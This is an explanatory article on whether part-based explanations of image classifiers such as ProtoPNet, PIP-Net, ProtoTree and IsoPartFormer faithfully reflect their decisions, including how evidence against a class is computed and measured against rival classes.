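# Testing whether part-based explanations of an image classifier reflect its decision, including parts that count against a class

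## How a part-based classifier decides and what its explanation claims

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as species of bird. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and people can't read the reason for a decision from a network's millions of learned numbers. A part-based explanation divides the pictured object into parts, such as the head and the wing, and states how much each part counted for or against a class. The explanation is faithful if it reports what the classifier used. An unfaithful explanation can still convince people, which matters to anyone who has to approve or contest the classifier's decisions.

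Suppose a photograph shows a blackbird with plain dark wings. The male red-winged blackbird has a red patch on its shoulder and this bird has none, so its wing should lower the score of the class "red-winged blackbird". The wing is an unmatched part, meaning that it is visible but does not look like the wing expected for that class. If a branch hid the wing, it would be an absent part. Both are evidence against a class, which is anything in the image, or missing from it, that lowers the class's score or its standing relative to other classes.

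### From pixels to class scores

A classifier first gives every class a number, the class score or logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If zₖ is the score of class k, its probability is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose that the blackbird photograph gets 4.5 for "red-winged blackbird" and 6.0 for "Brewer's blackbird", a species with plain wings, and that there are no other classes. The probabilities are then about 18% and 82%. Adding 10 to both scores would leave them unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The difference between one class's score and another's, or between one class's score and the mean of several, is a margin. A contribution is the amount that an explanation says a part added to, or took from, a class score or a margin.

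Two kinds of network produce these scores. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, layer after layer, and ends with a coarse grid of cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers (a vector) describing what the filters found in a window of the image, and this window widens with every layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into small square patches and represents each one by a vector, called a token. The tokens then pass through a series of blocks, each of which uses an operation called self-attention to mix information from all the tokens into every token. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) point out in *Keeping Parts Honest* that after a few blocks, a token that sits on a part therefore carries evidence from the rest of the image. They use the term leakage when information from elsewhere in the image enters the score credited to a part.

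### ProtoPNet, step by step

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the approach in *This Looks Like That* with ProtoPNet (prototypical part network). They trained it on photographs of 200 bird species, with the species name as the only label and no annotation of heads or wings. Many successors followed, and Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on this family of models in *This looks like what?*.

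An ordinary convolutional network first reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector. ProtoPNet compares these cells with its prototypes, ten for each species. A prototype is a learned pattern, stored as a vector of the same length as a cell's. At one stage of training, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest cell vector from a training photograph of the same species, so that a real image patch can illustrate it.

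For a new photograph, ProtoPNet computes the squared distance d² between each prototype and each of the 49 cells, and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small positive constant that keeps the result finite when the match is perfect. The similarity shrinks towards zero as the distance grows and never becomes negative. If ε is small enough to ignore, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7.

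ProtoPNet keeps only the largest of the 49 similarities for each prototype, so a wing prototype scores well if any cell resembles it. For each class, the last layer multiplies each maximum by a weight and adds up the products. It has no constant term, so the products sum exactly to the class score. A prototype's weight starts at 1 for its own species and below zero for other species, and later training pushes the negative weights towards zero. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker matches that species' head prototype with a similarity of 6.499 and its wing prototype with 4.392, and both values are weighted and added to the woodpecker's score.

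The blackbird's score of 4.5 could arise in the same way. Suppose "red-winged blackbird" has just two prototypes, a head and a wing with a red patch, each with a weight of 1. The head matches with 4.0 and the plain wing with 0.5. On a real red-winged blackbird, the wing might also reach 4.0, for a total of 8.0. Compared with that bird, the plain wing lowers the class's score by 3.5, but the explanation lists it as +0.5.

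To show where a match lies, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and overlays it as a heat map. It marks the most active region with the smallest box that encloses every pixel in the top 5% of the enlarged map. The class score is computed from the similarities and doesn't depend on the heat map or the box, which are made afterwards.

*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) lists later models that compare vectors by angle instead of distance, replace the plain maximum with another rule, or store a prototype as a probability distribution instead of a single point. Most still compare patches with prototypes and then add up weighted similarities.

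### Explanations built in and explanations added afterwards

Chen and colleagues contrast ProtoPNet with post hoc methods, which fit an explanation to an already trained network. Grad-CAM, the best known of these for images, takes the grids of activations from a late convolutional layer, one grid per filter, and measures how sensitive the class score is to each grid on average. It then adds the grids, weighted by those sensitivities, and displays only the positive part of the sum as a heat map.

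This procedure does not ensure that the network used the highlighted region. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network after permanently setting to zero the connections that would carry information from the bottom of the image. The lowest 54 rows of pixels, about a quarter of the image, could not affect the output, but Grad-CAM still highlighted objects there. This happens because Grad-CAM applies one sensitivity to a whole grid, although later layers may use one area of that grid and ignore another.

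ProtoPNet avoids this fault because its class score is the sum of the numbers it reports. Researchers disagree about how far this guarantees a faithful explanation. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, regard the reasoning of such models as correct by design, except for the step that turns stored vectors into pictures. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, would not assume this in advance: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." They cite attention weights in language models, which researchers had considered inherently interpretable until tests cast doubt on this.

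Nauta and Seifert's exception is also large, because a reader cannot inspect a vector of 128 numbers and has to rely on the picture. *Keep the Faith* (2023) accepts that ProtoPNet's decision follows from its distances, but proves with a toy network of two convolutional layers that an enlarged feature map cannot, in general, show which pixels mattered. For example, a 3 by 3 filter with a single 1 in one corner and zeros elsewhere shifts the whole picture by one cell. The heat map shifts with it, so it can highlight different pixels from the ones that mattered.

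### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. If a classifier rejects "red-winged blackbird", an explanation that cites the plain wing is plausible, since a birdwatcher would give the same reason. But it is unfaithful if the classifier actually relied on the absence of reeds in the background. In that case, an explanation that cited the background would be faithful, even though it would look like an error.

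Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because someone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Better performance by users is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn from the highlights when to trust the model, even though the highlights had nothing to do with its reasoning.

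Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, found a gap of this kind in brain scans. They trained a network to distinguish three types of tumour, once in the ordinary way and once with an added term that rewards Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. With the added term, the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%. Tests of what the network relied on gave mixed results. The new maps did better when the researchers restored pixels in order of importance (0.78 against 0.73) but worse when they deleted them in that order (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better), and a test that removed whole regions gave 0.57 for both. The study covers one dataset and one random seed, and the differences in the deletion and insertion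 scores are no larger than the spread between test groups. These results give no reason to consider the better-placed maps more faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it will fail on some input. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its intended use, given the model and kind of image.

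### Three claims in one explanation

For a part-based explanation, that question divides into three. Someone who reads "head +3, wing −2, score +1" will normally take it to mean all of the following:

1. The contributions add up to the class score (the sum claim).
2. Each contribution comes from the region shown (the region claim).
3. Changing a part changes the output by the stated amount (the change claim).

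The sum claim is the easiest to satisfy and the least informative. Tomczyk and colleagues remark that it would hold for any linear last layer, whatever the numbers entering that layer mean. For example, in a toy model with two parts, let h be the evidence for "red-winged blackbird" in the pixels of the head, and w the evidence in the pixels of the wing. Unlike ProtoPNet's similarities, h and w can be negative. For the plain-winged bird, h = 3 and w = −2.

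One classifier keeps the parts separate, with a head term of h and a wing term of w. Another lets information pass between the parts before it computes the terms, much as self-attention does, so its head term is 0.2h + 0.8w and its wing term is 0.8h + 0.2w. Both pairs of terms add up to h + w, so the two classifiers give every image the same score and can't be distinguished by their accuracy or by the sum of their terms. Yet their explanations rank the head and wing in opposite order whenever h and w differ.

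| | Parts kept separate | Parts mixed | Parts mixed, wing erased (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head term | +3.0 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Wing term | −2.0 | +2.0 | +2.4 |
| Class score | +1.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 |

The mixed classifier's explanation presents the plain wing as a reason to call the bird a red-winged blackbird, and the head as a reason not to. The region claim is false, because most of the wing's +2.0 came from the head. The change claim is also false, because a reader would expect the score to drop by 2 when the wing disappears, but it rises by 2. With the wing gone, the wing term increases from +2.0 to +2.4.

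Real classifiers show the same pattern. Tomczyk and colleagues tested a ProtoPNet on 200 bird photographs, using a vision transformer in place of the original convolutional network. When they painted over everything except the region behind a contribution, the reported evidence changed by 49% overall. Painting over the region itself left 83.7% of the evidence. The size of a region's contribution also poorly predicted the effect of removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.17, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

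Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, found a related failure while designing networks whose class score is an exact sum over pixels. One version classified synthetic images of shapes accurately, but its maps located the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. They attribute this to the early layers computing the answer and the later layers passing it into the map regardless of where the shapes were.

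The change claim can also fail on its own. Nauta and Seifert give the example of a car-tyre prototype, which still matches if someone masks one of the four tyres. Suppose the front tyre has a match score of 4.0, the rear tyre has 3.9, and the prototype's weight is 1. The explanation correctly attributes a contribution of 4.0 to the front tyre, but covering that tyre lowers the class score by only 0.1, because the rear tyre then gives the maximum match. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) draws the general distinction between dividing a prediction among its features and predicting what happens when someone alters a feature.

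The wider literature has its own names for these qualities. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, drew up a list of twelve properties of a good explanation, known as the Co-12, from earlier conceptual work on explanation quality. They then used the list to sort the evaluation methods in more than 300 papers, and found that a third of the papers that introduced an explanation method had evaluated it only with anecdotal examples. Three of the twelve bear directly on evidence for and against a class:

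- Correctness is how faithful the explanation is to the model.
- Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers.
- Contrastivity is how well the explanation distinguishes the outcome from alternatives, as in "why not a red-winged blackbird?"

The region claim and the change claim both fall under correctness. "Completeness" needs care because Sarpong and Commey, following common usage in work on additive explanations, use it for something close to the sum claim, namely that the contributions add up to the prediction minus its value for some baseline input. ProtoPNet's contributions add up exactly, but its explanation omits, by design, everything the convolutional network did to turn pixels into the vectors ProtoPNet compares.

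## Four ways a part can count against a class

The plain wing counts against "red-winged blackbird", but ProtoPNet reports it as +0.5. Other models represent the same wing as a subtraction, a missing requirement or a shortfall from a perfect match. Researchers call several of these computations "negative evidence" or "negative reasoning". *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) compared thirteen earlier architectures and found no agreed meaning. In some models, negative reasoning means drawing evidence from a missing feature, while in ProtoPNet it means that a feature is present and has a negative weight.

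The distinction matters because the computations treat a plain wing differently from a hidden one. They all start with numbers that measure how well some region of the photograph matches a learned pattern, but their last steps use those numbers in different ways. The bird calculations below use invented values.

### A feature of another class is present

In ProtoPNet, the weights connecting each prototype to other species start at −0.5, and Chen and colleagues keep all the prototype-to-species weights fixed during the first stage of training. During this stage, a patch that resembles the wing of a Brewer's blackbird raises the score of "Brewer's blackbird" and lowers the other 199 scores. Training can reduce errors only by changing the features and the prototypes, which favours prototypes that match only their own species.

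In the earlier ProtoPNet example, the plain-winged bird scored 4.5 for "red-winged blackbird". Suppose the model also has a prototype for the wing of a Brewer's blackbird, and the plain wing matches it with a score of 4.0. At the starting weight of −0.5, this match contributes −0.5 × 4.0 = −2.0, which lowers the class score to 2.5. If a branch hid the wing, there would be no match and nothing would be subtracted. A negative weight therefore penalises what is visible in the photograph, so it can distinguish a plain wing from a hidden one.

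The last stage of training shrinks the −2.0 through a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of all the wrong-species weights (an L1 penalty). Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on arguments of the form "this bird belongs to one species because it does not belong to another". With a final weight of −0.01, the Brewer's wing would lower the "red-winged blackbird" score by only 0.04. Seven of the thirteen architectures that Saralajew and colleagues compared use a penalty of this kind, so the starting weights in those seven are a poor guide to the trained models.

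Weights close to zero can still add up. With ten prototypes for each of 200 species, each class has weights on 1,990 prototypes from other species. If each of these weights were −0.001 and the average similarity were 0.5, together they would lower the class's score by about 1.0. Chen and colleagues' worked example of a woodpecker describes only the comparisons with a species' own prototypes, so a reader of such an explanation would not see this subtraction.

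Counting a feature against a class is older than ProtoPNet. Azizpour, Arefiyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spotlight the Negatives*, extended the deformable part model, a detector that represents an object as a set of templates whose positions can shift. A cow detector of this kind has templates for the head, back and legs. Azizpour and colleagues noted that horses often appear among a cow detector's most confident mistakes, and suggested a saddle or a horse's head as a negative part. For a given viewpoint, the score is

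score = Σ (best match of each positive part) − Σ (best match of each negative part)

and the detector keeps the viewpoint with the highest score. Suppose that a photograph of a saddled horse matches the cow's head with 2.0, its back with 1.5 and its legs with 1.0, for a total of 4.5. If the saddle template finds a match of 3.0, the score drops to 1.5.

Azizpour and colleagues stress that reversing the signs inside a template does not have the same effect as subtracting the score of its best match. Suppose the saddle template gives 3.0 on the saddle, 0.2 on the grass and −1.0 on the sky. The detector should find the 3.0 and subtract it. With reversed signs, the scores become −3.0, −0.2 and +1.0, and the search for the best match returns the +1.0 from the sky. The picture would gain a point because some part of it does not look like a saddle, which is true of almost any picture. The detector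 therefore has to find the best match before subtracting, as ProtoPNet does.

### A required feature is missing, or a forbidden one is present

A negative weight on a visible feature adds nothing to a class's score when that feature is missing. *Classification-by-Components* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a model in which a missing feature can count in favor of a class. The model learns patterns, called components, that do not belong to any one class. For each class and component, it learns three probabilities that add up to 1: that the component must be present, that it must be absent, and that it does not matter. For the handwritten digit 1, a vertical bar should be present and curves should be absent, while the stroke at the bottom does not matter because only some people write it. Evidence against a class can therefore come from a required component that the model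 does not detect or a forbidden component that it does.

A model can identify a class largely by what the image lacks. Saralajew and colleagues showed this on handwritten digits, an easy dataset. With ten components for the ten digits, the model nearly always learned one component per digit and recognised each digit by its resemblance to that component. When they allowed only nine components, the digit 1 had no component of its own, and the model recognised it mainly by the absence of a component resembling an 8. Accuracy was about 99.3% with either number of components.

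The original formula had a flaw, which Saralajew and colleagues corrected in their 2024 revision. It divided the evidence for a class by the total probability that the components matter to that class. Suppose that only one component matters at all, that the class requires it with a probability of 0.001, and that the model is certain to have detected it. The output is 0.001/0.001 = 1, which is complete confidence based on a component that the model itself treats as 99.9% irrelevant. The revision drops the "does not matter" probability and gives each class a fixed budget to divide among the components:

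p = Σₖ [rₖdₖ + (1 − rₖ)(1 − dₖ)] bₖ

Here dₖ is how strongly the model detects component k, from 0 to 1, and rₖ is the probability that the class requires it. bₖ is the component's share of the budget, and the shares for each class add up to 1. A component irrelevant to a class can have a share of zero. The result p replaces the class score.

Take a red shoulder patch as the component. "Brewer's blackbird" should not have one, so let r = 0.1. "Red-winged blackbird" should, so let r = 0.9. The bracket then has these values:

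| | Patch detected (d = 0.9) | Patch not detected (d = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Brewer's blackbird (r = 0.1) | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Red-winged blackbird (r = 0.9) | 0.82 | 0.14 |

For "Brewer's blackbird" without the patch, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86. If the patch has a share of 0.3, it contributes 0.26 to that class when absent and 0.05 when present. Its absence counts against "red-winged blackbird". A component with r = 0.5 gives 0.5 whatever the photograph shows, so it cannot influence the decision.

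The bracket can be written as (2r − 1)d + (1 − r), which for r = 0.1 is 0.9 − 0.8d. A forbidden component is therefore a negative weight plus a constant, which the class gains when the component is missing. ProtoPNet's last layer has no constant, so a class gains nothing when another species' feature is missing.

Saralajew and colleagues tested the revision by attaching it to the network of PIP-Net, a model whose last layer allows only positive evidence. On the dataset of 200 bird species, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.8%. When they removed negative reasoning from the revised model, accuracy fell to 28.6%, and they attribute the gain to negative reasoning. The drop is weaker support for this than it appears, because PIP-Net reaches 84.3% without negative reasoning. In the revised model without negative reasoning, the positive weights for each class also had to add up to 1.

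The two restrictions can combine to cause errors. Suppose Brewer's blackbird and the red-winged blackbird both have a glossy head, but only the red-winged blackbird has a shoulder patch. The whole budget for "Brewer's blackbird" goes to the head, while the budget for "red-winged blackbird" is split equally between the head and the patch. If both features are detected at 0.9 in an image of a red-winged blackbird, the classes tie at 0.9. If half the budget for "Brewer's blackbird" could go to the absence of the patch, that class would score 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, breaking the tie. A model with a fixed budget needs some way to use absence when one class has all the features of another plus one more.

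ProtoTree uses absence without adding up contributions at all. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, arranged prototypes in a decision tree, with one prototype at each fork. The model finds the region of the photograph closest to that prototype and converts the distance into a probability:

P(present) = exp(−distance)  P(absent) = 1 − P(present)

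Each path through the tree ends at a leaf, which holds class probabilities. The model multiplies the probabilities along the path to get the leaf's weight, and its prediction is the weighted average of the leaves' class probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a path to the scarlet tanager includes the presence of a red chest and a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye.

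In the blackbird example, suppose a tree has two forks, the first testing for a glossy head and the second for a red shoulder patch. If the distances are 0.2 and 2.0, the probabilities that the features are present are 0.82 and 0.14. A leaf for "red-winged blackbird", with both features present, gets 0.82 × 0.14 = 0.11. A leaf for "Brewer's blackbird", with the head present and the patch absent, gets 0.82 × 0.86 = 0.71. The remaining 0.18 goes to the branch for birds without a glossy head. Any probability that one side of a fork loses because the patch is missing goes to the other side. The patch's effect also depends on the head, because the model multiplies their probabilities. If the head's probability were 0.1, the patch could move at most 0.1 from one leaf to the other, and a single signed number per part would not describe this dependence.

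Nauta and colleagues also tried following only the most probable path, which used about eight prototypes per photograph and gave the same answer as the full tree in 99.9% of cases. Such a path is short enough to read, but an "absent" entry helps only if the reader can tell what is absent. Every path starts at the top of the tree, where Nauta and colleagues found that prototypes were sometimes less clear than those lower down. Some prototypes were not bird parts. One tree used a green leaf to separate the gray catbird from the black tern, because most of the training photographs of terns had sky or water behind them.

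ProtoTree treats a prototype as absent when no region of the photograph closely matches it. The revised Classification-by-Components model, when attached to PIP-Net's network, likewise uses the strongest detection anywhere in the image. A plain wing and a hidden wing can therefore have the same effect in both models, because the red shoulder patch goes undetected in either case. An explanation that includes "no red shoulder patch" does not establish that the shoulder was visible.

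### A visible part matches poorly

To treat the two cases differently, a model has to locate the wing before judging what the wing looks like. IsoPartFormer, a classifier designed by Tomczyk and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. It separates the object from the background and divides it into parts, six by default. It learns this partition without human labels for the parts, and uses the same set of parts for every class.
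2. It passes the patches of each part through a vision transformer alone, with their positions measured from the centre of the part, and averages the resulting tokens into one vector. Self-attention then has no other patches from which to bring in information.
3. It compares that vector with the class's prototype for the same part.
4. It encodes each pair of parts together and compares the result with a prototype for the pair.

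The class score is the sum of all the part terms and pair terms. For a part, the term is

s · w · (cos − 1)

where s is a learned scale that all parts and classes share, and w is the part's share of the object's area. The cosine measures how far the part's vector and the prototype point in the same direction, and it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for unrelated vectors and −1 for opposite ones. A perfect match therefore contributes zero, and anything less is a penalty. The pair terms have the same form, with a scale of their own, and each pair counts equally.

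In ProtoPNet, the best match for a wing prototype might be on the tail. IsoPartFormer compares wings only with wing prototypes, so it always compares a plain wing with the red-winged blackbird's wing prototype, however little the two look alike.

The constructed example below scores the plain-winged blackbird this way, using three parts, a scale of s = 20 and only the part terms.

| Part | Share w | Cosine, red-winged | Term, red-winged | Cosine, Brewer's | Term, Brewer's |
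|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.2 | 0.90 | −0.4 | 0.85 | −0.6 |
| Body | 0.5 | 0.90 | −1.0 | 0.88 | −1.2 |
| Wing | 0.3 | 0.30 | −4.2 | 0.90 | −0.6 |
| Total | 1.0 | | −5.6 | | −2.4 |

The wing's term for "red-winged blackbird" is 20 × 0.3 × (0.30 − 1) = −4.2, three quarters of the total penalty. The head and the body both fit "red-winged blackbird" slightly better than "Brewer's blackbird", so the wing alone puts "Brewer's blackbird" ahead. If these were the only two classes, softmax would turn the gap of 3.2 into a probability of about 96% for "Brewer's blackbird".

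Every term in the table is negative, even for the winning class, because the formula measures each part against a perfect match. A minus sign alone is therefore not evidence against a class. Removing the −1 from the formula would raise the two classes' scores by 20 points each, to 14.4 and 17.6, without changing the probabilities.

A term of zero is also ambiguous. The wing's term is zero if the wing matches perfectly or if a branch hides it completely, because its share w is then zero. Only w distinguishes the two cases, so an explanation that omits it can present a hidden wing as a perfect match.

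A poor match also matters less when the part fills less of the visible area. If the bird faced the camera and its wing filled a tenth of that area, the same poor match would lower the class's score by only 20 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 1.4. The formula has no separate weight for how well a part distinguishes species, so a small part with a decisive marking has limited influence. That influence comes from the part's cosines, which can differ more between classes than those of other parts.

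The example simplifies the real model in two ways. First, it omits the pair terms. In the full model, the head-wing and body-wing pairs would also respond to the plain wing, so its effect would be spread over three terms. On the bird dataset, Tomczyk and colleagues measured an accuracy of 91.9% with pair terms and 90.8% without them. To find out what the pairs contribute, they prevented the two parts of each pair from exchanging information through self-attention. Accuracy stayed at 91.8%, the same as for the unrestricted model trained from the same random seeds. They conclude that a pair term captures the joint appearance of two parts, not an interaction that attention computes between them.

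The other simplification is treating the wing as a separate part. Tomczyk and colleagues needed ten parts instead of six to separate the wing from the body, and accuracy with ten was 91.1%. With fewer parts, the plain wing would lower the match of a larger region, and the explanation would attribute the penalty to that region.

The prototypes appear to be specific to their species. Tomczyk and colleagues looked up the training images closest to the red-winged blackbird's prototypes, and the image for the shoulder region showed the red patch. Across all species, 96.2% of the parts in training images were closer to their own class's prototype than to any other class's. This supports treating a low cosine as a mismatch with the species, although the figure comes from images the model was trained on.

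### Only matches can add

PIP-Net's last layer cannot subtract from a class score. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues) describes the network's decision as a scoring sheet. The network gives each prototype a presence score between 0 and 1, multiplies each presence score by a non-negative weight, and adds the results to get the class score. A missing part leaves the class score unchanged.

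One reason for this design is that it allows the model to abstain. If a photograph contains none of the learned patterns, every class scores close to zero. Nauta and colleagues trained PIP-Net on 37 breeds of cats and dogs and set thresholds that accepted 95% of the pet photographs. The same thresholds accepted only 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. Low scores would be a less reliable reason to abstain if absent features could raise a class's score, because a photograph with none of the learned patterns also lacks every feature that counts against the class.

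In PIP-Net, a part's absence can still decide the outcome, but through the weights on other features. For example, with two prototypes, a glossy head and a red shoulder patch, "red-winged blackbird" might have weights of 5 for the head and 8 for the patch, while "Brewer's blackbird" has 8 for the head and none for the patch.

| | Red-winged blackbird | Brewer's blackbird |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wing (head 0.9, patch 0.05) | 4.5 + 0.4 = 4.9 | 7.2 |
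| Red patch (head 0.9, patch 0.9) | 4.5 + 7.2 = 11.7 | 7.2 |

The classifier identifies both birds correctly. But for the plain-winged bird, the explanation for "Brewer's blackbird" includes only the head, which looks the same in both photographs. The decision changed because the patch was missing, yet the patch appears only as a contribution of +0.4 to the losing class. The sum on the scoring sheet is correct, but a reader has to know that the patch could have added 7.2 to see why "red-winged blackbird" lost.

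Saralajew and colleagues also criticized leaving the size of the weights unconstrained. In a PIP-Net trained on birds, they found an average weight of 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay, so the same presence score can count more toward one species than another. In another example, PIP-Net classified a fish crow as a common raven. The closest match was a patch of feathers that correctly indicated a crow, but a weaker match with a raven's hooked beak had a larger weight and contributed more to the decision. To put the parts in the right order, a reader should rank them by similarity multiplied by weight rather than by similarity alone.

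Even when the last layer has no negative weights, one feature can also suppress another earlier in the network. At each location, PIP-Net applies a softmax across its prototypes, so their scores there add up to 1. If "plain dark wing" scores 0.95 at a location, "red shoulder patch" can score at most 0.05 there, even before the last layer is applied. Nauta and colleagues used the softmax so that each image patch would belong to a single prototype.

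### How to identify the mechanism from the last layer

Anyone with access to a trained model can find out how its last step counts evidence without running new experiments on images. The following checks use the trained weights because these may be far from their starting values.

1. **Look for branches.** If the model multiplies probabilities of "present" and "absent" along a path, it uses absence as ProtoTree does. There are then no additive contributions to read.
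2. **Find the value of a perfect match.** Work out what a part contributes to a class when it matches perfectly, when it matches poorly and when it is out of sight. If a perfect match gives zero and every other match gives less, the model penalises visible parts for matching poorly, as IsoPartFormer does. Check whether a hidden part also gives zero.
3. **Check the signs of the weights.** If the inputs and the weights are never negative and there is no constant term, only matches can add, as in PIP-Net. For each class, note the largest amount that a missing part could have added.
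4. **Identify the patterns with negative weights.** If they are typical of other classes and there is no constant, the model counts the presence of those features against the class, as ProtoPNet does. Multiply each negative weight by the pattern's average match over a set of photographs and add up the results, since many small weights can matter together. The class's own prototypes in such a model still behave as in PIP-Net, and a poor match with one of them merely adds little.
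5. **Test any constant term.** If the inputs run from 0 to 1, a class follows the rule of Classification-by-Components when two conditions hold. Its weights plus twice its constant must add up to 1, and the constant must be at least as large as the negative weights combined, ignoring their signs. For a single component with r = 0.1, the weight is −0.8 and the constant is 0.9, which gives −0.8 + 1.8 = 1. The constant then includes credit for features that are missing. If either condition fails, treat the layer as one with ordinary negative weights and a fixed offset for each class.

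## Choosing what a contribution is measured against

In the IsoPartFormer example, the plain wing's term is −4.2 for "red-winged blackbird" and −0.6 for "Brewer's blackbird". Both numbers are negative, even though the wing is why "Brewer's blackbird" scores highest. A reader needs to know what each number is measured against before calling the wing evidence for or against a class.

### Different terms, same decision

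Adding the same amount t to every class score does not change the softmax probabilities, because exp(t) cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction:

exp(zₖ + t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + t) = exp(t) exp(zₖ) / [exp(t) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)] = pₖ

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, point out that t can vary from image to image, as long as it is the same for every class. It can therefore be added to the term for a single part. Adding 2 to both wing terms changes them from −4.2 and −0.6 to −2.2 and +1.4. The class scores rise from −5.6 and −2.4 to −3.6 and −0.4, so the margin is still 3.2 and the probabilities do not change. Adding 5 instead would make the wing terms +0.8 and +4.4, and the wing would appear to support both species.

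*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2018) proves the same result for models that add up a separate curve for each feature and class. It plots six such models with three classes and a single feature. The curves all rise in one model, all fall in another and oscillate in a third, yet the six models make identical predictions. In one of the six, the curves for two classes rise, but only one of those classes becomes more probable.

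Training does not determine which version a model ends up with, because it depends only on the model's probabilities. Lerma and Lucas demonstrated this on VGG19, a convolutional network for everyday photographs. They added ten times the total activation in the top left cell of the last grid to every class score. The network's output probabilities stayed the same, but Grad-CAM maps computed from a single class score moved to the top left corner of the picture, even when the object, such as a football or a dog, was elsewhere. Maps computed from the probabilities did not move. The manipulation was deliberate, and they mention only as a possibility that ordinary training could produce something similar. Their earlier paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), describes the general case, in which an input that raises all the class scores by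 the same amount, however large, has no effect on the decision.

### One class alone

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude from the same argument that individual class scores are "meaningless on their own". They hypothesize that maps made from single scores still usually look sensible because a class score also reflects how typical the image is of that class, which isn't necessarily related to telling classes apart. When they trained networks to strengthen the link between scores and typicality, the maps became clearer, but accuracy in the main experiment fell from 78.0% to 72.2%.

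A single-class term in a part-based model can have a similar meaning. The wing's −4.2 measures how far the wing falls short of the red-winged blackbird's prototype, which helps a reader judge whether it looks right for the species. But the term's sign does not reliably show whether a part counts for or against the species in the decision. The body's term is also negative, even though the body slightly favours that species.

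### The contribution to a margin

Subtracting one class's terms from another's removes anything the two have in common. If zₐ and z_b are the scores of two classes, and each is a sum of terms for parts i, then

zₐ − z_b = Σᵢ (zₐ,ᵢ − z_b,ᵢ)

Each bracket is a part's contribution to the margin of class a over class b. Adding the same amount to both terms leaves the bracket unchanged.

| Part | Term, Brewer's | Term, red-winged | Contribution, Brewer's over red-winged |
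|---|---|---|---|
| Head | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Body | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Wing | −0.6 | −4.2 | +3.6 |
| Total | −2.4 | −5.6 | +3.2 |

Reversing the order of the classes reverses the sign of every contribution. The wing therefore contributes −3.6 to the margin of "red-winged blackbird" over "Brewer's blackbird", which makes it evidence against "red-winged blackbird" and for "Brewer's blackbird".

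These numbers are in units of log odds. The softmax denominator cancels when one probability is divided by another, so the margin is the natural logarithm of pₐ/p_b, however many other classes there are. The wing's +3.6 multiplies the odds of "Brewer's blackbird" over "red-winged blackbird" by exp(3.6), or about 37. The head and the body each multiply them by about 0.82, which leaves odds of about 25 to 1.

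The subtraction cannot repair leakage. If information from the head has entered the wing's terms, it can also affect the difference between them.

### One rival

A margin over one rival explains why the model chose this species rather than that one, which suits a reader who already has an alternative in mind. Choosing a different rival can highlight a different part. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) modifies Grad-CAM to explain a class's score minus a fraction of a similar class's score. For one photograph, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted a bird's yellow neck and chest, but the similar species also had yellow on their bodies. Comparisons with the three closest species moved the highlight to the wing, the head and the back respectively.

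Zhang, Gu and colleagues also tested the choice of rival on a dataset of 525 bird species. They masked the 5% of pixels that each map ranked highest, then measured how much more the target class's probability fell than that of the most similar class. The difference was 0.174 without a rival, 0.198 with the model's second choice as the rival, 0.178 with its third and 0.174 with its fourth. As they acknowledge, comparing with the second choice directly optimises this measure, so its higher score is weak evidence that it is the best rival in general.

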